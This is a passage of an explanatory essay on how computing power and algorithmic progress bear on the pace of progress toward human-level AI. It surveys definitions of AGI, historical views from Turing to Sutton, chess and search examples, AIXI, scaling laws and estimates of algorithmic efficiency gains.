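# Computing power and the expected pace of progress toward human-level AI

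## What do gradual progress, human-level AI and computing power mean?

Human-level AI is a machine system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as people do it. Researchers have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive. Many of their predictions depend on whether machine intelligence improves gradually or in jumps, and on how much easier the problem becomes as computers get faster and cheaper. If progress mostly follows the supply of computing power, and that supply grows steadily, progress should be fairly steady too. But if progress depends on a missing idea, someone could find it at any time, and the computers needed to use it may already exist.

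A good deal of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things, so the words come first.

### Compute and algorithms

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation available to build or run a system. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that "compute" can also mean the speed of a processor, in FLOP per second, or the chips themselves. A total in FLOP is like the litres of water in a bath, while a rate in FLOP per second is like the litres per minute from the tap, so a forecast that confuses the two is unreliable.

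A person doing one sum every second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to match one second of work by a chip that performs a quadrillion (10^15) FLOP per second. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running at full capacity, which real training runs don't reach, 100,000 chips of that speed would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. All eight billion people alive, each doing one sum per second, would need about 3.4 billion years to do as many.

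Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers. Training feeds the network examples and adjusts those numbers when its output is wrong. Training compute is the calculation needed to produce the model, and the developer pays for it once. Inference compute is the calculation needed each time someone uses the model, so the expense recurs with every request. Developers can improve results by increasing either one. So-called reasoning systems, for example, write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more inference compute per question and gives better results on hard problems in mathematics and programming.

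Compute is also used to search for a good design. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, lists this search separately from training one design and from running it. The group tends to think that the search takes far more computation than the training, and the training far more than the running.

Algorithms are the methods a system uses to learn and answer. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. Effective compute combines physical compute with algorithmic progress. If a laboratory has ten times as much physical compute as before, and its methods now need only a fifth as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fiftyfold.

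### What "gradual" can mean

Someone who calls AI progress gradual may mean that it has no large jumps, that it is slow, or that weaker versions of each ability appear before stronger ones. Each of these claims can be true while another is false.

A discontinuity is an advance that lands well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts measures its size by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level. On one long-running list of chess-program ratings, 2007 brought a bit over five years of progress at once. The ten events in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) were much larger, each worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure. The group excludes cases where a measure rises above zero for the first time. For example, the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, even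 though it is unimportant.

Pace is a separate matter, as two invented test scores show.

| Score | Start | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Grows 10% a year, plus one 50% leap in month eight | 100 | 103 | 160 | 165 |

The doubling score rises steadily by about 19% a month, with no jumps. It ends the year at eight times its starting value, and another year at the same rate would bring it to 64 times. The other score has a discontinuity, a 50% leap equal to a little over four years of its usual growth, but it finishes far behind. The same leap in the doubling score would equal only about ten weeks of growth. So the faster a field is already moving, the bigger an advance has to be to count as a jump.

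A model's time horizon, the length of task it can manage measured in human working time, is a real measure similar to the doubling score. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, which is at least a threefold gain. Two measurements can't show whether progress between them was smooth, but they do show that weaker agents came first and that stronger ones followed within a year. For anyone who worries about having time to react, pace may matter more than smoothness. A legislature would probably cope better with one leap followed by a decade of little change than with several years of smooth progress at eightfold a year.

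The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known statement of the idea that weaker versions come first. In a line quoted in the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, he says that before there is incredibly powerful AI, there will be AI that is "merely very powerful". Christiano ties both stages to economic growth and expects years between them, but the essay points out that progress can be continuous even if the gap is shorter. Weaker versions also come first in ordinary software. AI Impacts observes that a good new audio player can be copied onto many machines, but people take it up gradually because they already have one that is only slightly worse.

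The same analysis also gives a contrasting example, the word processor, which is useless when half-built. A technology like this could improve steadily during development and still seem to outsiders to arrive suddenly. Whether AI is more like the audio player or the word processor is an empirical question, and much of the case for gradual progress depends on the answer.

### Rival definitions of human-level AI

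Human-level AI is also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and could take the place of human intelligence in practically any phase of operations. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2026 paper, coined the term independently in 2001. People have since applied it to many kinds of systems, and how near AGI seems depends heavily on the definition used.

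Human-level AI may already exist by the loosest of the well-known definitions. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. It is unclear whether these scores meet the standard of "most economically valuable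 work", because the definition doesn't list the work or set a passing score.

Forecast dates for human-level AI are decades later when the definition covers nearly everything that professionals do at a desk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the median date, if it happens, at 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, said 2047.

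An even stricter standard covers all human work. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about two versions of it. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both require only that the technology be feasible, not that anyone sell it, so in that respect they are easier to meet than the institute's test. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation, and the two dates should be close.

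In the latest survey, with answers from December 2024, researchers gave even odds of the all-tasks version of human-level AI by 2042 and of the all-occupations version by 2098, 56 years later, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the dates differ so much, but they think differences in the definitions and in the framing of the questions may play a part. The gap is about three times the 19 years by which the all-tasks date moved between the 2016 survey and this one, over eight years of AI progress, so a forecast year means little without its definition. The press and others have reported the all-tasks figures much more widely, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

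*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by cognitive abilities rather than jobs, as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

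A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% before 2030. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them, so a line through those two scores stays at zero. Neither line is a serious forecast, and models released since may well score higher, but the example shows how an average can hide the one weakness that matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI exists, reads the standard strictly, as requiring parity across the whole profile, so the systems tested in 2025 fail it whatever their total.

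Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, though not all the same ones, and would rate a system on each by the percentage of people it beats. They would compare it with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Beating the median member of that group at everything is a much lower bar than beating a 90th-percentile lawyer at law. Yet by the time a system clears even the lower bar on its weakest faculty, it will probably be far above people on its strongest. The first system to qualify as "human-level" under any definition that requires every ability at once will therefore be superhuman at most things.

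Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers in an October 2026 Cybernews poll said AGI already exists. This is less surprising given how much the standards differ.

### Necessary, sufficient, or just helpful

People also confuse different claims about the role of compute. An amount of compute is necessary if nobody can build human-level AI with less, and sufficient if nothing else is needed. No amount is literally sufficient, because an idle data centre does nothing, so people who call compute sufficient usually mean that it would be enough when combined with known methods. Compute may also make the problem easier, with each addition reducing the insight or luck that the builders need.

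Easing is the least familiar of these, so here is a made-up example. A laboratory has 1,000 candidate designs, one of which works, and a fair trial of each takes 10^22 FLOP. With 10^23 FLOP it can try only ten, so it needs a good theory of which ten to try. With 10^25 FLOP it can try them all and needs no theory. The laboratory had enough computing power to run the working design in both cases, but the larger amount made that design easier to find.

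Researchers have long disagreed about the role compute plays in AI progress. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in *Basic Questions* that the computers of 30 years before were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them", though he acknowledged that others thought much faster machines were needed as well as new ideas. If he was right, the world has a hardware overhang, meaning far more compute than the right software would need, and the arrival of that software could bring a very sudden gain. If compute mainly helps people find the right software, each increase should bring some progress, and a sudden gain is less likely.

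A related dispute is whether engineers must copy the brain, the one working example of human-level intelligence. Whole brain emulation would run a model of a particular brain on a computer, in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. A successful emulation would, almost by definition, be sufficient for human-level AI. People disagree about whether anything like it is necessary, or whether a machine need only match the brain's amount of calculation, or not even that. Gubrud's definition made the brain's complexity and speed part of the target, whereas Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, however it does so, which gives a copy of the brain no special standing.

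The remaining dispute is whether current systems differ from people in degree or in kind. Researchers call these systems' abilities jagged because the same system may answer expert-level science questions and then miscount the objects in a picture. Current systems may be the weaker versions of human-level AI that a believer in gradual progress would expect, in which case more of the same improvement would lead to human level. Or they may be a different kind of system, and their scores could keep rising smoothly without ever reaching human level. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they are enough. However, 22.3% said AGI already exists, so at least three of the researchers must believe that it is here without being sure that current methods can produce it.

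## Does more computing power make human-level AI easier to build, or only possible?

People who agree that human-level AI still needs a breakthrough can disagree about whether faster computers bring it closer. One view is that once computers are fast enough to run the right program, more speed doesn't help anyone write it. The other is that each increase in speed makes a working program easier to find.

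### Turing, McCarthy and the missing program

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and wrote that the problem of building a machine to play it well was "mainly one of programming". He estimated that parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so engineers probably didn't need to make the machines any faster. Memory was a greater constraint. He would have been surprised if the game took more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, at least against a blind opponent. That was about half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but a hundred times what he thought very practicable in 1950.

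Turing was more worried about writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was thrown away. (Sixty people at that rate, working every day for fifty years, produce about 1.1 billion digits.) To save time, he proposed writing a program like a child's mind, with very little built in, and then teaching it. The first child machine would probably be poor. The experimenter would see how well it learned, try another, and keep the better of the two. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

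This proposal means Turing doesn't fit neatly on the "only possible" side. It involves searching through machines one at a time, and a faster computer can test more of them in a working lifetime. Turing didn't conclude from this that more computing power would make human-level AI easier to build, but later writers did.

McCarthy held the first view more firmly. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) explained why he believed the computers of the 1970s had been fast enough. He argued that if a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do as well as a person, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was chess, where grandmaster-level programs substituted calculation for understanding. He expected that people who better understood the mental mechanisms involved in chess could write equally strong programs that calculated far less. In *Robot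 Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy, his adviser, jokingly put the shortfall in ideas at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

### Moravec, Legg and Sutton

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. His own work led him towards this view, because his laboratory's mainframe in the early 1970s was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at around 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) because research groups bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. The power available to each program then began to double every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs started to read print,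 recognise speech and drive cross-country.

Moravec also described how the extra speed changed programmers' work. At 1 MIPS, people crafted the best programs by hand to get the most out of every instruction. At 10 MIPS, text-reading programs still relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, so the computer did work that had previously required human ingenuity.

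The economist Robin Hanson doubted that these examples proved much. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because processor speed seemed to limit progress there. They had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by a program's knowledge instead, and he saw no particular reason why faster chips should help with those. This is a fair objection to the evidence, since fields that depend on processor speed will improve as processors get faster. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. The distinction between speed and knowledge has since become less sharp, because programs that learn from examples use compute to acquire knowledge. A shortage of knowledge can therefore become a shortage of compute and data.

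Shane Legg (2009) agreed with McCarthy up to a point. He wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that computing power probably no longer determined whether AGI was possible, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. But he thought more computing power would still help, because a more powerful computer is a better tool for searching for algorithms and can make do with less efficient ones, including some that used to be too slow.

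The broadest claim comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, who says in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. In the 1970s, for instance, statistical speech recognisers that did much more computation beat rivals that encoded what people knew about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that this happens because researchers treat the available compute as fixed. If it were fixed, adding their own knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help at first. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, much more compute becomes available, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use it.

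His examples are all successes (chess, Go, speech and vision), and he doesn't count general methods that used plenty of compute and failed. Someone also had to invent the winning methods. Modern vision systems still have convolution built in, and applying the same small pattern detector across the whole image is a human idea about pictures. So the essay is better evidence about which ideas last than about whether compute can succeed without ideas. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that compute plus general methods keeps winning, but asks how wide a range of problems this holds for.

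### Trading compute for insight

A simple model helps to separate these positions. Designs with the same ability can need very different amounts of compute. Muehlhauser (2012) imagines two agents that are equally good at achieving their goals and observes that the one using much less computation seems to be working more intelligently. In this model, insight is whatever lets a design work with less compute. At each level of insight, a working design needs some minimum amount of compute, so the hardware people have determines how much insight they need.

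The table gives invented figures for two worlds, each with five ideas to discover.

| Ideas found | Minimum FLOP, smooth world | Minimum FLOP, missing-idea world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^36 | 10^100 |
| 1 | 10^33 | 10^97 |
| 2 | 10^30 | 10^94 |
| 3 | 10^27 | 10^91 |
| 4 | 10^24 | 10^88 |
| 5 | 10^21 | 10^21 |

In the smooth world, a laboratory with 10^24 FLOP has to find four ideas, while one with 10^27 FLOP needs only three, so a thousand times more hardware replaces one discovery. In the missing-idea world, both laboratories need all five ideas. With only four, the laboratory with more compute still falls short by a factor of 10^61, and no growth in hardware will close that gap. Once someone finds the fifth idea, that laboratory has a million times more compute than it needs, which is a very large hardware overhang.

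McCarthy's view fits a world in which human-level AI depends on missing ideas, while Moravec's fits one in which progress is smooth. If ideas are missing, outsiders could watch four important discoveries happen and see almost no effect.

Legg's first reason concerns how people find ideas, which the table doesn't show. If researchers search blindly for a program made of binary choices, with no sign of success until every choice is right, doubling the compute lets them cover one more choice. With 1,000 times more compute, they can cover about ten more. Turing's program had a billion digits, so ten more would hardly matter. Insight can help much more. In a reply to a reader, Legg said that each useful hint from neuroscience shrinks the space that contains a working design, and that the space shrinks exponentially as hints accumulate.

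*AutoML-Zero* (2020), a project that set a computer to search for machine-learning algorithms from scratch, illustrates the trade between computing power and human design. The researchers built in very little human design, so the search had to find the model and its training method together. It produced algorithms that could compete with neural networks trained in the standard way. But this open space of possible algorithms was harder to search than the spaces used in earlier projects of this kind. The designers of those projects had in effect done part of the search themselves by filling the spaces with good solutions.

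More computing power helps least when the search is blind. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. Moravec thought that intelligence was more like the lock that clicks. In his reply to Hanson, he estimated that evolution produced natural intelligence with at most about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures. That many blind trials could settle only about 60 binary choices, and Moravec's paper puts the human genome at a few billion bits. Many different genomes would have worked, so this comparison exaggerates the difficulty of blind search, but the gap is so wide that evolution must have found small steps that were useful on their own. More compute makes the search much easier if engineers can find similar steps, but it hardly helps if a half-right design works no better than a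 wrong one.

### Exhaustive search and AIXI

Chess shows how quickly a search can use up extra hardware. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move ahead means checking 35 positions. Looking two moves ahead (one by each side) means checking 1,225, and looking three ahead means checking nearly 43,000. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can therefore search only about two moves further (log 1,000 ÷ log 35 ≈ 1.94). In Go, where a player has roughly 250 moves, the same increase in speed adds about one and a quarter moves.

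Good ideas can change these returns. According to Moravec, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second and looked an average of 14 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Checking every line of play to that depth would have taken it about 650,000 years per move. Chess programs avoid most of this work by pruning, which means they stop examining replies to a move once they find one that refutes it. Ideal pruning cuts the total to about 2 × 35^7 positions, which Deep Blue could examine in around eleven minutes. Pruning can therefore speed up the search as much as a 30-billion-fold increase in computing power. It also increases the benefit of later hardware, since 1,000 times more compute lets a program look about four moves further ahead with ideal pruning, instead of two without it.

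Poor returns don't have to stop progress when hardware grows exponentially. Over about forty years, chess machines became able to explore roughly ten million times as many move sequences, and Moravec's chart shows their ratings climbing steadily from 800 to over 2,700. He also credits a handful of good ideas and stored openings and endings for this improvement.

In 2007 McCarthy still called Go programs very bad players. He blamed this on their not dividing the board into parts and analysing each one separately, as people do. Programs later mastered the game by combining search with learning from games against themselves, which Sutton counts as another success for general methods. McCarthy was right that Go needed more than faster search, but the methods that worked also needed a great deal of compute, and they didn't copy how people divide the board.

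The limiting case of search is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. At each step, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced all its observations so far, and gives each one a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter therefore counts about 1,000 times as much. AIXI then calculates how much reward each possible course of action would bring if each program correctly described the world, and chooses the action with the highest weighted average reward.

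The definition fits into a single equation, but no computer can run it exactly, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all. Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. Its work per decision grows in proportion to t × 2^l, so each extra bit doubles the work. Hibbard, writing about a universal predictor that is similarly easy to define, notes that 2^n exceeds an estimate of all the computations in the history of the universe once n passes 400, and 400 bits is only fifty characters of text. Even if computers doubled in speed every year, after a century they could handle programs only 100 bits longer, or about twelve characters.

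If intelligence means earning reward in any computable environment, as it does in Hutter's theory, then AIXI shows that unlimited compute could replace nearly all further insight. It also shows how much compute this can take. People who expect hardware to make AI easier to build must assume that compute can replace insight far more efficiently than this across the range of compute that someone could actually build.

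### Objections to the easing view

Critics often object that no amount of computing power produces an AI by itself. *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* puts "Moore's Law hence AI!" first among the weak arguments in favour, referring to the long trend towards cheaper computation. Wlodzislaw Duch, one of Moravec's commentators, recalled that the fifth-generation computer project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and that not much came of it.

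The complaint is correct, but the view that more computing power makes human-level AI easier to build doesn't require computing power to be enough on its own. A reader replying to the same essay imagines that hardware had stopped improving in the 1970s. The best algorithms people could find for human-level AI might then need too much computing power to use, or even to experiment with. In that case, researchers couldn't learn from their failures or run the finished system.

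Hanson asked Moravec why, if computing power drives progress, most AI researchers shouldn't be fired and the rest given supercomputers. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers share a fixed budget, their computers double in power every year, and the machines become powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. If the budget pays for only ten researchers, each with a supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and a larger group has more chances to be lucky. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but insisted that computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time.

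The value of extra compute can also change within one career. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced, said that in about 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field lacked algorithms. The paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, then showed that training a bigger model improved its results on many practical tasks. By 2024 he knew what he would do with the bigger computer, and he would have asked for more after that. He added that this might not last forever. His account suggests that a field can be held back by a lack of ideas at one time, and a few years later can readily use more compute in place of new ideas.

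A more technical objection comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length a version by Ramez Naam, who gives the example of computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet the field's problems are still hard. A trillion times more compute can handle a problem a million times larger if the work grows as the square of the problem's size, but only 40 units larger if the work doubles with each added unit. Naam thought the work of designing intelligence might also grow this steeply, in which case hardware growth would achieve little.

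Naam was arguing against the idea that an AI could improve itself at a runaway pace, and his argument has less force against human-level AI. Complexity theory describes how work grows as problems get larger without limit, whereas human level is a fixed target that human brains reach with finite resources. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out, in a passage that Gwern also quotes, that the same limits plausibly apply to brains. To outdo people, machines would only need approximate methods that work better than the ones people use, not exact solutions to every hard problem.

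Many of the frightening results also concern the worst case or a perfect answer. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. With 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. No computer could check them all, but Gwern reports that people have solved a problem of that size. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, researchers had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, which is precise enough for almost all intelligent work.

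This reply removes a supposed barrier, but it doesn't show that hardware is enough. Finding a good approximation takes insight, and the best routes came from running clever methods on fast machines. McCarthy thought that success at such problems depended on properties of the problems and methods that nobody had yet identified precisely. Researchers may already have good enough approximations for human-level thinking, or they may still be missing one.

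Even if human-level AI gets easier to build every year, that alone doesn't tell us when it will arrive. In the smooth case shown in the table, a forecaster would also need to know how many ideas remain, how much compute each one saves and how quickly people will find them. Suppose someone thinks the remaining gap is equally likely to be anything from one to twenty factors of ten. The next tenfold increase in effective compute then has a 5% chance of being enough. Someone who allows for up to forty factors would put the chance at 2.5%, and neither could use hardware prices to show which estimate is right.

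In 2009 Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He based those dates not only on hardware but also on a guess that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to fill the role of the brain's cortex. One reader asked how he could be so confident when people with similar knowledge disagreed. McCarthy reported that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and he concluded that nobody could predict the date.

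The easing view implies, even without a date for human-level AI, that ideas that failed on slow machines deserve another try on fast ones. Moravec thought this was already happening in the 1990s, when approaches long dismissed as fruitless began to work.

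## How much of past progress came from computing power?

Moravec and McCarthy both used chess to argue about whether hardware or ideas mattered more. Chess is useful for this because records of chess programs' strength go back to the 1950s. Researchers have since used those records, and similar ones from other fields, to estimate how much compute contributed to progress.

### Chess and other long records

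On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten showed that chess programs' ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the performance of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially. He thought it plausible that work on designing better machines would bring similarly diminishing returns.

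The returns look better when measured by the odds of winning instead of Elo points. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains the same number of points every year improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Grace (2013) pointed out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress that is slowing down by one measure is always speeding up by some other.

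Felten's graph can't show how much of the rise came from hardware, because algorithms were improving too. Grace estimated the contribution of algorithms by subtracting the rough contribution of faster machines from a field's total progress. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and her noisy estimates were consistent with hardware causing about half of that. Hardware also seemed to cause about half the progress in Go and in a set of physics simulations. In factoring, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power rose ten-thousandfold, but she couldn't tell how much of the growth in digits was due to hardware. Across the tasks she studied, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the total.

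Some people have made much bigger claims for algorithms. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes the US president's science advisers, who wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson's Overcoming Bias post on a draft of Grace's report, describes a calculation that became 43 million times faster, with a factor of 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. But people may choose such cases because the algorithms improved so much, and Grace trusted competitions more than examples picked afterwards. In competitions between programs that solve logic problems, she found gains of only 5–15% a year, while retrospective surveys of the same field showed much faster progress.

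*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) used records from five fields to measure how much of the variation in performance was associated with variation in compute. The share ranged from 49% to 94% across the fields. Within each field, every tenfold increase in compute was associated with roughly the same improvement in performance.

| Field | Improvement with ten times more compute |
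|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | One-third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

As the easier wells ran out, BP's success rate for a given amount of compute fell by 14 percentage points a year, so the company would have had to roughly double its compute every year to keep its overall success rate from falling.

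In the chess data, which run from 1957 to 2019, programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year while their compute grew by 38% a year. Compute explained 88% of the variation in ratings, far more than the half that Grace found. One likely reason is that a statistical fit of ratings to compute also attributes to compute the effects of anything that improved alongside it, including algorithms. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading of their results, but they also cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. Old programs also play much better on new machines. Because better algorithms and more compute can each raise a program's rating substantially, no single percentage can settle how much each contributed.

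### How a scaling law works

The returns to compute are easier to measure in language models, because researchers can train the same design at many sizes and see how its error changes. These models learn by predicting the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. Their error, or loss, is high when they give a low probability to the word that actually comes next. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as training compute grows:

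L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how quickly the removable part of the loss shrinks as C grows.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this formula to small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They set E at 1.9 and found A to be 86.2 and α to be 0.093. With 10^16 FLOP, the removable part of the loss is about 2.80, and adding E gives a total of 4.70. A thousandfold increase in compute divides the removable part by 1,000^0.093, or about 1.9, which reduces it to 1.47 and the total to 3.37.

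A loss of 4.70 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among about 110 equally likely options. At a loss of 3.37, there are about 29 options. Another thousandfold increase would bring the loss to 2.68, or about 15 options. Each step cuts the loss that can still be removed by nearly half, so the loss falls smoothly, but by a smaller amount each time.

The same question arises for test results, because predicting words isn't the same as being able to do things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that ten times more training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. This is close to the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Scores have risen by roughly the same amount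 with each of many tenfold increases in compute, much as happened in chess. But the estimate comes from comparing different models, so better methods may account for some of the gain here too.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

If a 2021 model reached a certain loss with 10^21 FLOP and a 2023 model reached the same loss with 10^20, methods appear to have become ten times more efficient in two years, or about 3.2 times per year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, applied this reasoning to hundreds of past models to produce the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress. It estimated how much of the improvement more compute could explain and attributed the rest to algorithms. It found that the compute needed for a given result fell by about two-thirds each year.

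According to Gundlach and colleagues, this amounts to a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, while the physical compute used in training grew by about seven factors of ten. Since 22,000 is a little over four factors of ten, compute accounts for about 60% of the combined growth. That is within the range Grace's results suggest, although she studied different problems by different methods.

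Economists measure productivity with the same kind of subtraction, and it has the same weakness. Whatever the measured inputs don't explain counts as better methods, so an improvement in training data, for instance, counts as algorithmic progress. The models with the most compute may also use the best methods, which makes the two hard to separate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a correction that Parker Whitfill proposed in 2025 for this sort of bias could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

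Other estimates include the later stages of training, which refine a model after it has learned to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues list two such estimates, one of a 3.5-fold gain per year and the other of a tenfold gain. Over five years, the first would compound to about 500-fold and the second to 100,000-fold, a gap that makes these estimates an unreliable basis for forecasts. But leaving out the later stages would miss an important source of progress, since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

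*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures progress by test results instead of loss, which measures how well models predict text. It places 179 models on one scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, without assuming anything about how ability depends on compute or time. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, so the gains aren't just a result of using loss as the measure. The estimates don't show whether a laboratory with little compute would have benefited as much.

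Compute still seems to matter most among the leading models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni, 2026) found that higher training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Across language models more generally, company-specific effects explain 14–18% of the differences, so some developers have methods that their rivals lack.

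### Algorithms that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible for the 22,000-fold gain. They first ran ablation experiments, replacing newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measuring how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

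The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the researchers got only 7.9-fold when they combined the improvements. Even after they added generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their parts for each word, the total was just 76-fold. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

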